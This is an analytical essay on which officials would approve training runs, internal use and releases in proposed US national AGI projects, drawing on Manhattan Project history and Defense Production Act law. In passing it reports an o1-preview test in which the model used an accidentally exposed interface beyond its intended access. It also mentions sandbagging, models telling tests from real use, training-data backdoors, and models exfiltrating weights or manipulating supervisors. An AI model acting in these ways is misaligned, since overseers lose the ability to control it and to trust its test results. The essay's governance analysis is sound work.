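# Who authorizes frontier training and deployment decisions in national AGI project proposals

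## The decisions in frontier development and the proposals that assign them

A national AGI project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not the companies involved stay private. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is a system that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. Writers often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Private companies build today's most capable, or "frontier", models, and their executives largely decide when to train a larger one and when to release it. A national project would transfer some or all of those decisions to other people or institutions.

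### Four proposals

Much of the discussion draws on four American texts from 2024 and 2025, and they are not the same kind of text.

*The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), is mainly a prediction. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", although he also argues at length that government control would be better than the alternatives.

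Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect national security. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, sent on November 19, 2024, lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its ten key recommendations. All twelve members voted for the report, but Congress may ignore the recommendation.

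In April 2025, Jeremie Harris and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a group that investigates the national security implications of AI, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. Over twelve months, they had interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They leave a project's legal form open and focus on problems any version would face: theft and sabotage, control of the AI itself, and abuse of power by the people in charge.

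Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) under the Pivotal Fellowship. She assumes the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features. She takes no position on whether centralizing would be wise.

These differences affect how much readers can rely on each text. Aschenbrenner is making a forecast, so it would be unfair to fault him for not supplying an organization chart. The Commission did ask Congress to act, but only in a few lines. It had consulted experts and held a hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, though Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, objected the day after the recommendation in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that the Commission seemed to have had little input from AI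 experts. The key findings that precede the recommendation in its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) concern rivalry with China in chips, cloud computing, models and data, and none addresses how to control an AGI. Harris and Harris say much more about control, but many of their interviewees are anonymous and the public copy has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check a good part of it.

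The proposals are also somewhat inconsistent about what the project would build. The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Harris and Harris write about superintelligence from the start. Building either would involve much the same steps.

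### One model, from plan to use

Someone must commit the computing power for a scale-up (a training run that uses more computation than any the project has done before), and that can require a new data center. Harris and Harris report that many critical components for such sites have waiting lists of several years. Everyone they spoke to, including people in the intelligence community and the Department of Energy, agreed that a superintelligence cluster's energy use would reveal it to rivals. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the machines over several states would not help, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. China would therefore know of the project from the start, and Harris and Harris expect it to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

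The commitment therefore has foreign-policy consequences before any model exists. The official who approves it decides from a budget, a forecast and perhaps an intelligence briefing, whereas an official who approves a release can examine a finished system.

The forecast is the weak part because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, researchers do not understand well how performance depends on training computation, and new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. Companies have responded by tying their tests to growth in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for gains from better algorithms. Twice the computation with algorithms twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. She writes that OpenAI's policy at the time was to test at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A run with sixteen times the effective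 compute of the last one would therefore require four tests under OpenAI's policy, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's. Anyone who approves the whole run at the outset, with no further check, approves all of that growth at once.

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes a hypothetical case in which the choice is hard. Safety measurements on the current generation of models are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months might clarify them. Meanwhile, intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and is racing ahead with them. More testing could not settle whether to delay, because the decision also depends on what China is doing. It seems to require both a technical safety team and a security official.

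Once the run is approved, pre-training begins. This is the long computation in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and it can happen without anyone outside the project knowing. An intruder who can write to the training data may plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that later gives the intruder some control over the model. A former Mossad cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst possible outcome was an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian backdoor. Hastings-Woodhouse adds, without estimating the likelihood, that a sufficiently capable model might copy its weights off the project's machines or manipulate its supervisors before training has finished. If she is right, a single approval at the start is not enough, because the model changes throughout the run, and someone with the power to stop it has to keep monitoring it.

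In post-training, the next stage, developers take the raw model, improve it in particular fields, add safety features and make it cheaper to run. A common problem is a fix that only seems to work. If developers rush to train away a bad behavior, the model may show it only when nobody is testing for it. People inside the leading companies told Harris and Harris that the temptation to patch a problem and deploy quickly is strong. Whoever approves the model at this stage can test it instead of relying on a forecast, but the tests may mislead. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell a test from real use, and warns of sandbagging, where a model scores below its true ability on a test of dangerous skills. An approver therefore needs to know how far to trust a good result.

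Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the project, above all for AI research. Harris and Harris heard in early 2025 that the leading laboratories planned to build AI agents that automate AI research, use those agents to build better ones, and repeat. A hidden flaw in one generation could then carry over into the systems it helps build. A spy can also still steal the weights of a model that no customer has ever used, and a staff member can still misuse it. Supervision gets harder as the work speeds up. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if automated research ran thirty times faster, people might have to spend thirty times as many hours on review, or more, to keep pace.

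Approval of internal use also faces much less outside pressure than approval of a release. There are no customers to complain or journalists to try the product, and the researchers who ask for permission want the faster research for themselves. This seems to me the strongest reason to treat approval of internal use as a separate decision.

The model may then receive further permissions, such as access to the internet, sensitive data or more computing power. Harris and Harris describe a test of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, in which the task was to recover text from a software container, a sealed-off environment for running programs. A bug stopped the container from starting. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found an interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. This did no harm, but it was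 possible only because the model had access it was not meant to have.

A project may also loosen its containment on purpose, for example so that a model can support offensive cyber operations. This changes the risk even though the model stays the same. A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) may hold for a model on an isolated network but fail once that model can reach the internet. Approval at this step therefore has to cover a particular model with a particular permission. A project could grant dozens of these permissions, each of which may look minor beside a product launch.

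External deployment is release to the public, customers or other agencies. The familiar worry is that outsiders will misuse the model, for instance to develop biological weapons. Some deployments are much easier to reverse than others. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can cut off access, but nobody can recall weights that have spread, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in her discussion of theft.

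In a national project, public release might come late, or not at all for the most capable models. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects companies to turn to civilian applications after an initial period of danger, while military uses stay with the government. If a law required approval only at release, such a project could train a model, set it to work on AI research and connect it to the internet without asking anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse accordingly proposes checkpoints that a model may not pass without formal approval. Her examples fall before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal deployment and at each expansion of permissions, and do not include public release.

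Strategic use (for military, intelligence or diplomatic ends) raises a different question, because a model can work exactly as its developers intended and still do great damage. Harris and Harris fear that one person at a console could launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else's approval. A rival government might also see a new capability as a threat and respond to it. The approver has to judge whether the state should take the action at all, and under what legal authority. An engineer's assurance that the system is reliable is only part of the basis for that judgment.

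Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep such judgments separate from technical safety as far as possible, but she acknowledges that the line will blur. Her example is a model that makes forecasts for the government. Engineers can measure how often it produces misleading predictions, but they are no better placed than others to judge whether a forecast might bring about the event it predicts, or how adversaries would respond to American forecasting. Fear of falling behind a rival can also change how much technical risk people will accept.

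### Proposing, advising and deciding

A person can take part in any of these decisions without having the power to make it. Proposing means putting a training run or a use of the model forward for decision, and advising means giving an opinion that the decision-maker may reject. The decision-maker may still be legally required to respond to advice. For example, the Department of Energy must answer recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it need not accept them.

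The power to approve a training run differs from the power to veto it when the official holding that power does nothing. A run that needs approval cannot start until the official agrees, so an absent or undecided official delays it, whereas a run subject only to a veto goes ahead unless the official objects in time. In a project under pressure to move fast, this difference could matter as much as who holds the office.

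Halting means stopping a training run or deployment that is already under way, and restarting means letting it resume. Different people can hold these two powers. Under rules like those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, an engineer who sees a model in training probing the network around it could stop the run immediately, much as a worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. The engineer could not approve the run or restart it. If only the engineer's director can restart it, the director controls how long the pause lasts and could end it within the hour if the alarm seems unwarranted, unless another rule prevents it.

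A decision right is the recognized power to approve, refuse or halt a given step. It does not include making proposals or giving advice, however influential the adviser. The power must be recognized, which makes it different from control of the machines. An engineer with the right password can stop a training run without having the authority to do so, and an official with full legal authority may be unable to stop one if the data center staff refuse to carry out the order.

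## Command through the president and cabinet

A national AGI project could give the president final authority over every decision, and the president would delegate some decisions to cabinet secretaries, generals or project staff. Aschenbrenner and the Commission both invoke the Manhattan Project, which worked roughly this way. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman had final authority over it but rarely used it. Other people made most of the decisions about what kind of bomb to build and how fast.

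### Who decided what in the Manhattan Project

On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, briefed Franklin Roosevelt on a possible atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb would work and what it would cost. This approved the research, but Bush needed further authorization from the president to go on to production.

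A Top Policy Group handled broad policy. Its five members were Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. Bush made the final decisions on recommendations for construction contracts. In late November he sent Roosevelt a scientific committee's estimate that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt answered with a handwritten "OK" on January 19, 1942. By then Bush had appointed the heads of the main research programs and put an engineer from Standard Oil in charge of pilot plants.

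It is hard to say exactly when the president approved production. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, dates the decision to mid-1942, when Roosevelt agreed to bring in the Army Corps of Engineers to manage a full-scale program. The Department of Energy describes a later approval, on December 28, 1942, but its historians add that "no single decision" created the project and that earlier commitments had made this one almost inevitable. A president who reserves the right to approve a scale-up could end up in the same position, because refusing becomes very expensive once project staff have bought the land, ordered the chips and hired the builders.

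The Army took charge of construction in the summer of 1942, and for a few months nobody could settle disputes between its officers and the scientists. The commanding officer, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a production site in Tennessee to study it further, while the scientists wanted to buy it at once. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, the Army then put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project, and he acted to obtain the site within two days. Bush and Stimson also set up a Military Policy Committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office, partly to give scientists better access to decisions. The Top Policy Group kept its authority over broad policy.

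In his December 1942 *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush described the committee as "in general charge" of developing and making the bomb and of the plans for its use, and Groves as "in executive charge of the work". The Department of Energy compares the arrangement to a large corporation, with the committee as its board of directors.

The committee's largest scale-up was a plant to separate uranium by diffusion. Engineers had almost finished designing a ten-stage test plant, which they hoped to complete by the middle of 1943. The committee planned to start designing and building the full 4,600-unit plant without waiting for the test plant. Physicists put the chance that the product would explode at 95 percent or better, and said they could not be surer without about 13 kilograms of it, the smallest amount that could explode. Whoever approves a very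 large training run must similarly rely on a forecast.

The committee asked Roosevelt to give the project top priority for materials and staff, and to request at least $315 million from Congress on top of the $85 million it already had. It also asked him to let the government indemnify its contractors. Bush raised the project's gravest safety risk with the president as a reason for this indemnity, writing that the process for making plutonium carried a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area of unknown size.

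The president also depended on what his officials sent him. Groves (1943) recorded in the committee's August 1943 minutes that the next report would go to Roosevelt only after Marshall, Stimson and, if available, Wallace had cleared it.

Britain also had the right to veto the bomb's use. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised not to use the bomb "against third parties without each other's consent" (reprinted by the International Churchill Society, 2023). On July 4, 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told a joint committee at the Pentagon that Britain agreed to the bomb's use against Japan (Bundy and Makins, 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). The consent clause did not cover building the bomb.

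Harry Truman had become president that April. In May, with his approval, Stimson formed the Interim Committee, an advisory group of mostly civilians. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's official mandate, which covered wartime controls, publicity and postwar policy. But the members also advised on the bomb's use. On June 1 they recommended dropping it as soon as possible, without warning, on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, though they said the final choice of target was a military decision.

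Some scientists had argued for a demonstration first. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence raised the idea on May 31, and the committee rejected it, in part because the bomb might be a dud. A group of project scientists led by James Franck then wrote a report favoring a demonstration in an uninhabited area. The committee's own scientific advisers disagreed, and on June 21 the committee kept to its recommendation.

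Groves later said the committee existed less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He had reason to play down civilians' influence, but Arthur Compton, one of the scientific advisers, also remembered that the bomb's use seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start. An AGI project could easily end up with a similar advisory board, whose members add legitimacy to a decision they had little chance of changing.

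Stimson had more power alone than the committee he chaired. Groves's target group wanted to bomb Kyoto, and Stimson struck it from the list because of its importance to Japanese culture. Stimson raised the matter with Truman again on July 24, and Truman agreed emphatically, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. In an interview almost twenty years later, Groves still regarded this as "interference".

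By May 1945, people far below the president had already narrowed the choices for using the atomic bomb. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, found that scientists and engineers at Los Alamos and a handful of lower-level air officers had until then handled targeting almost entirely among themselves, and had gradually settled on a weapon suited to cities. Malloy also found no evidence that any high-level official ever considered whether to use the bomb, as opposed to how, where and when. Engineers on an AGI project could limit a president's options in the same way, for example by training a model mainly for offensive cyber operations years before anyone asks the president about using it.

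On July 25, 1945, the acting Army chief of staff, Thomas Handy, ordered General Carl Spaatz to drop the first bomb after about August 3 and further bombs on the listed cities as soon as they were ready. Accounts differ slightly on who approved the order. Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* attributes the draft to Groves and the approval to Truman and Stimson. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* notes that the letter mentions only Marshall's and Stimson's approval, but adds that Truman gave the ultimate authorization. Malloy thinks officials almost certainly discussed the order with Truman, but Truman never signed it or any other order on using the bomb against Japan.

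Truman may not have understood what he was authorizing. He wrote in his journal that day that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes this as an honest mistake, though he says most scholars disagree with him. He also thinks it is unclear whether Truman realized that two bombs would fall in quick succession. Truman's first full briefing on the project, on April 25, lasted at most 45 minutes. A president's legal authority over a technical project is worth much less if he does not know what his staff will do with it.

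The second bomb fell on Nagasaki on August 9, and Spaatz needed no new order to drop it. The next day Groves informed Marshall that a third might be ready by August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it without "express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

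Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, takes the memo as a sign that Truman had asserted personal control over future use. Before August 10, 1945, atomic attacks would continue unless the president stopped them, but from then on they could resume only if he agreed. A president who approves a whole series of training runs in advance, each to start as soon as the chips are ready, would be in Truman's earlier position, because the runs would go ahead unless the president stepped in.

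### Aschenbrenner's chain of command

Aschenbrenner wants a similar line of authority for superintelligence because of its military power. In Situational Awareness he claims that a lead of a few months could decide a war and that superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Whoever commands it would therefore command the strongest military force in the world. He argues that no company's chief executive should have that command, since democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control military force. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal.

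He also rules out a nonprofit board, because nobody elected its members either. He adds that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He does not name the case but probably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week.

He also thinks private control would be physically dangerous. Companies have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. An executive could even stage a coup without the staff's help, because AI systems would by then be doing most of their work.

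Aschenbrenner also bases his case on speed. He expects the situation to change every week once AI systems are doing AI research, and he doubts that regulators who spend years on evaluations and standards could keep up. He thinks someone would have to make hard decisions on ambiguous evidence, much as commanders do in war. He is not confident that a government project would do this well, but he thinks startups would do it worse.

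The argument from military power is strongest for decisions about strategic use. If a model can disable another country's power grid, there is a very strong case for letting elected leaders decide whether to use it that way. The argument is weaker for training, since the president commands the Air Force but does not approve each stage of a fighter jet's design. To justify putting training runs under the same command, Aschenbrenner must also show that a model is dangerous before anyone uses it, because spies might steal it or its developers might lose control of it. He argues for both claims at length, but they mostly support having competent, well-guarded supervisors. Showing that those supervisors should answer to the president requires a further argument.

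Aschenbrenner says little about the chain of command and names no office that would approve a training run, an internal deployment or a release. He expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with its contractors. He also thinks Congress will probably have to take part, because the project would cost trillions of dollars and need checks and balances. He calls the rest "a story for another day". Near the end of the chapter, he asks what a sane chain of command would look like and observes that hardly anyone has tried to work it out.

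His one concrete suggestion, in a footnote, is that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Senators could then question the nominees in public and vote on their appointment, but they would not vote on training runs. The president could usually dismiss an official who refused to approve a training run.

He makes the suggestion because, he writes, neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. This is only partly right: Truman knew very little as vice president, but his predecessor, Wallace, attended Roosevelt's October 1941 meeting with Bush and belonged to the Top Policy Group. The comparison is still useful because the president alone decided whether a vice president took part.

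Aschenbrenner also hopes for a coalition of democracies, perhaps modeled on the Quebec Agreement, and expects that allies would provide "helpful checks and balances". Under that agreement, Britain could refuse consent to the atomic bomb's use in 1945. He does not say whether Britain, Japan or South Korea would have a similar right over the use of a superintelligence, or whether that right would extend to training. If it did, the president would no longer have the final word on American decisions.

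Because the proposal names no decision-maker, the president or an official the president chose would decide by default. If the Defense Department ran the project through contracts, the secretary of defense and a program office under the secretary would probably decide. If the project followed the wartime pattern, the president would approve the budget and the general plan, while a committee and a project head would choose the training runs.

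*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review on a personal website, found that as of May 21, 2026, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for a national AGI project. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong.

### The Commission's recommendation

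The Commission asked for a project and specified two powers for the executive branch. Congress would give the branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and associated funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the government's system for ranking defense orders. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating would put the government first in line for chips, transformers and anything else the project needed. It would not let the government seize private property.

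Under this plan, Congress creates and funds the project, the executive branch signs the contracts, and the secretary of defense sets the priority of its orders. The plan assigns no one to approve or stop a training run, a scale-up or a deployment. A DX rating can get the project its chips sooner, but it does not determine what should be trained on them. The executive branch includes everything from the Energy Department to the intelligence agencies, so the term does not identify who would decide. Congress could name one official in the law. If it did not, the president would choose.

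Contracting power would give the government some control over scale-ups. An agency that pays for a data center can decline to pay for a bigger one, and money was also one of Roosevelt's main means of control. "Multiyear" commitments weaken this control, because the agency gives up the chance to refuse each year. Contracting power would give the government even less control over internal deployment, because a company that already has the model and the machines can use the model for AI research without buying anything.

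Ball's main complaint is that the Commission explains none of this. The report is nearly 800 pages long, but its fullest account of the policy is the recommendation itself. As far as Ball could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in the report. Based on the wording, he tentatively guessed that some of the authors had inserted the passage to see how the public would react.

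Ball says the Commission should have asked several questions about decision rights, including who would lead the project and whether the top companies would merge. Someone would have to choose among the companies' different technical approaches to AGI and decide whether the public gets the finished system or the government keeps it. Ball doubts that the Defense Department would be good at choosing the right mix of data centers, such as the balance between those for training models and those for running them. He also points out that in 2024 the government was investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia under antitrust law and trying to break up Google. One part of the executive branch could therefore be suing the companies that another part wanted to combine.

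Ball's complaint seems fair, because the person in charge of such a project would have enormous power. The wartime record suggests an answer to at least one of his questions. In 1942 the Military Policy Committee continued three methods of making bomb material, at a much higher cost, because it did not think it safe to drop any of them. A national AGI project could likewise fund several companies' approaches at once, though each additional large model would need its own approvals.

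### The National Security Council

The National Security Council already exists to bring together the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense, and other senior officials to consider questions like these. Aschenbrenner does not mention it in his chapter, and the Commission gives it no role in the recommendation.

Under the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, the National Security Council advises the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy, assesses risks to the country and makes recommendations. The Act gives it no power to approve or refuse anything, so a training run the president wanted could go ahead even if every other member opposed it.

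In practice, the Council's committees of cabinet members and their deputies work through most disputes before the president sees them, and its staff help decide which questions reach him and how they are presented. A disagreement between the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department over a new training run would probably go to one of these committees. A president could also order that no scale-up start until the secretaries of defense and energy had both agreed. That order would give them real decision rights, rather like those of the Top Policy Group under Roosevelt, but only for as long as the president left it in place.

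### The comparison with nuclear launch

Presidential command is most extreme for nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Rebecca Gibbons, 2026), an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, describes the rule of sole authority, under which the president can order a launch without the agreement of any cabinet member or general. An aide with the necessary equipment follows him everywhere so that he can give the order from any location.

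Gibbons compares the president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of AI companies, who can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She considers both arrangements dangerous because so much depends on one person. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to launch first, and in polls most Americans say they are uncomfortable with sole authority. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Gibbons is not discussing a presidential AI project, but she sees nuclear command partly as a warning, while Aschenbrenner takes it as proof that the government can be trusted with superintelligence.

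They agree, though, that a president is more constrained than a company executive. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the vice president and cabinet can declare him unable to serve under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, and officers can refuse an order that violates the laws of armed conflict. Gibbons concedes that there are legitimate questions about how well these constraints work. Company leaders have no democratic mandate, and she thinks they face few consequences when they depart from their stated missions.

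Aschenbrenner answers people who fear government control by pointing to the checks on the American military. It could already kill most of the country's civilians or seize power, he writes, but courts, laws, divided powers and norms, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, prevent it. He adds that nobody proposes to check the government by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. He trusts the country's courts, laws and norms, which have lasted for hundreds of years, more than any structure a laboratory has designed for itself.

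The existing legal restraints on presidents are a good argument against private command, but it is less clear that they would work on decisions within an AGI project. An officer ordered to bomb a city can compare the order with the laws of war, but an engineer ordered to start a reckless training run has no such law to consult, because the order itself harms nobody. Removing a president through impeachment requires a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate, and members of Congress cannot object to a run they don't know about. The Twenty-fifth Amendment is meant for a president who cannot do the job, and would be hard to use against one who is merely taking too much risk.

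The usual defense of sole authority over nuclear weapons is that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, which leaves no time for a vote. That argument also applies poorly to training, because a large training run takes weeks or months and its data center can take years to build. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that conditions will change from week to week, several people could meet and decide within a day. Speed is a better reason for sole authority in certain strategic uses, such as defense against a cyberattack already under way.

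Aschenbrenner worries that a company's chief executive could stage a coup without employees because AI systems would be doing their work. He also expects superintelligence to transform the armed forces within a few years, with AI systems and robots that operate at ten to a hundred times human speed or more. If those systems replace the officers who might refuse an illegal order, the president would no longer need those officers' cooperation either. Someone would have to decide during training which orders the systems should refuse, and under the plans that Aschenbrenner and the Commission describe, that person would work for the president.

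## What the executive branch can already order

If a president began a national AGI project without a charter from Congress, no official would have recognized authority over private companies' training runs. The president could direct government laboratories, but to direct the companies, officials would have to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, chiefly the Defense Production Act and export controls. In disputes with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Trump administration threatened to use the Act in February 2026 and imposed export controls that June.

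### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry toward military needs. Its powers of compulsion are in Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains how each might apply to AI.

The best-established power is the priority order. An agency attaches a rating to its order, and the supplier must fill it ahead of work with a lower rating or none, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025). The Commission wanted one such rating, called DX. An agency with a rated order for Claude would get the same Claude as everyone else, but sooner. Agencies use priority orders regularly, including for software.

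Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract that it can fulfill but would rather refuse. He may allocate goods, services and facilities among users on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials have barely used it since.

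The Act gives all these powers to the president, but presidents have delegated most of them. Under Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012, the energy secretary holds the Title I powers for energy. The commerce secretary holds them for materials, services and facilities not assigned to another department, which would include chips and data centers. The Defense Department places rated orders for its own programs. In a project without a charter, Commerce could decide who got the chips and Energy could decide who got the electricity, while Defense would probably sign the contracts. The president could reassign these powers with a new executive order.

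Title III of the Defense Production Act authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand industrial capacity, and a president might try to use it to build data centers. But purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one shortage require an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A frontier data center would cost far more than $50 million.

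Title VII lets officials demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies also had to disclose the results of certain safety tests. They did not need permission to begin training. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

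The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials therefore cannot use the Act to take ownership of a company's data center.

Even the remaining powers are temporary, and most of them lapsed in October and November 2025. In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap budget law that funds the government through December 11 and extends the defense production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). If these authorities lapse, a project that relies on priority orders could lose its priority with suppliers before its data center is finished.

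A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This may limit the president less than it seems to, because he declares national emergencies himself.

### How rationing chips could stop private training

The Act does not require anyone to get permission to train a model. However, Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government could use it to monopolize computing power, which might amount to a ban on frontier training runs outside the government's own project.

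If the Defense Department placed large enough top-priority orders for chips and cloud computing for the project, suppliers would have little left to sell to anyone else. This would slow other companies down but leave them the machines they already had. Commerce could go further with an allocation order. Without examining any models, it could tell cloud companies to reserve their largest data centers for the project, or to rent them to others only on condition that nobody trained a model above a certain size. A developer that rented its computing power would then have to stop its training run. One that owned its data centers might receive an order as well, since the Act covers "facilities".

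Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but she adds that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One obstacle is that before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might pass this test if the project needed most of them. The finding would be much harder to defend if officials only wanted to stop a company's training run, because the test is about shortages, not what other buyers plan to do.

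Courts might also object under the major questions doctrine, which makes judges skeptical when an agency claims vast power from an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion in the Act, but he thinks an order gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. A ban on private training would move far beyond such access. The government would reply that Congress wrote the allocation power in nearly the broadest language available. Baker doesn't dispute the breadth, but he calls it the sort of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

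### The threat against Anthropic

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday evening to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) first reported the ultimatum. If Amodei refused, the department would either invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would force many military contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work. At the time, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems.

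Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. The department had agreed to those terms, but in January Hegseth directed that within 180 days all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use."

Amodei answered on Thursday that his company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act, according to Lawfare, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead. Anthropic would continue to serve the military during a six-month transition. The threat to use the Act lasted three days, and the department never issued an order under it.

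The dispute was mainly about deployment, specifically how the military could use a finished model. It might also have involved training, because a senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on which of these the department wanted. If it wanted the same model on different terms, it could claim to be asking for an existing product, and the allocation power mentions "conditions". Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without restrictions to anyone, so the department was asking for a new product. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, considers neither argument "a slam dunk", though Rozenshtein suspects the Act's broad wording favors the government.

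A retrained Claude would look much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have interpreted the Act to let them force companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees and argues that Congress would have clearly said so if it had intended this. The regulations also let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

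The FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one federal magistrate judge in New York refused to allow, are a partial precedent. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which does not itself give the government power to compel production, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic might also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

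Refusing such an order can bring criminal penalties, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to block it within days. But Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone could make companies give in. Anthropic did not, although other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI for classified work.

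### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

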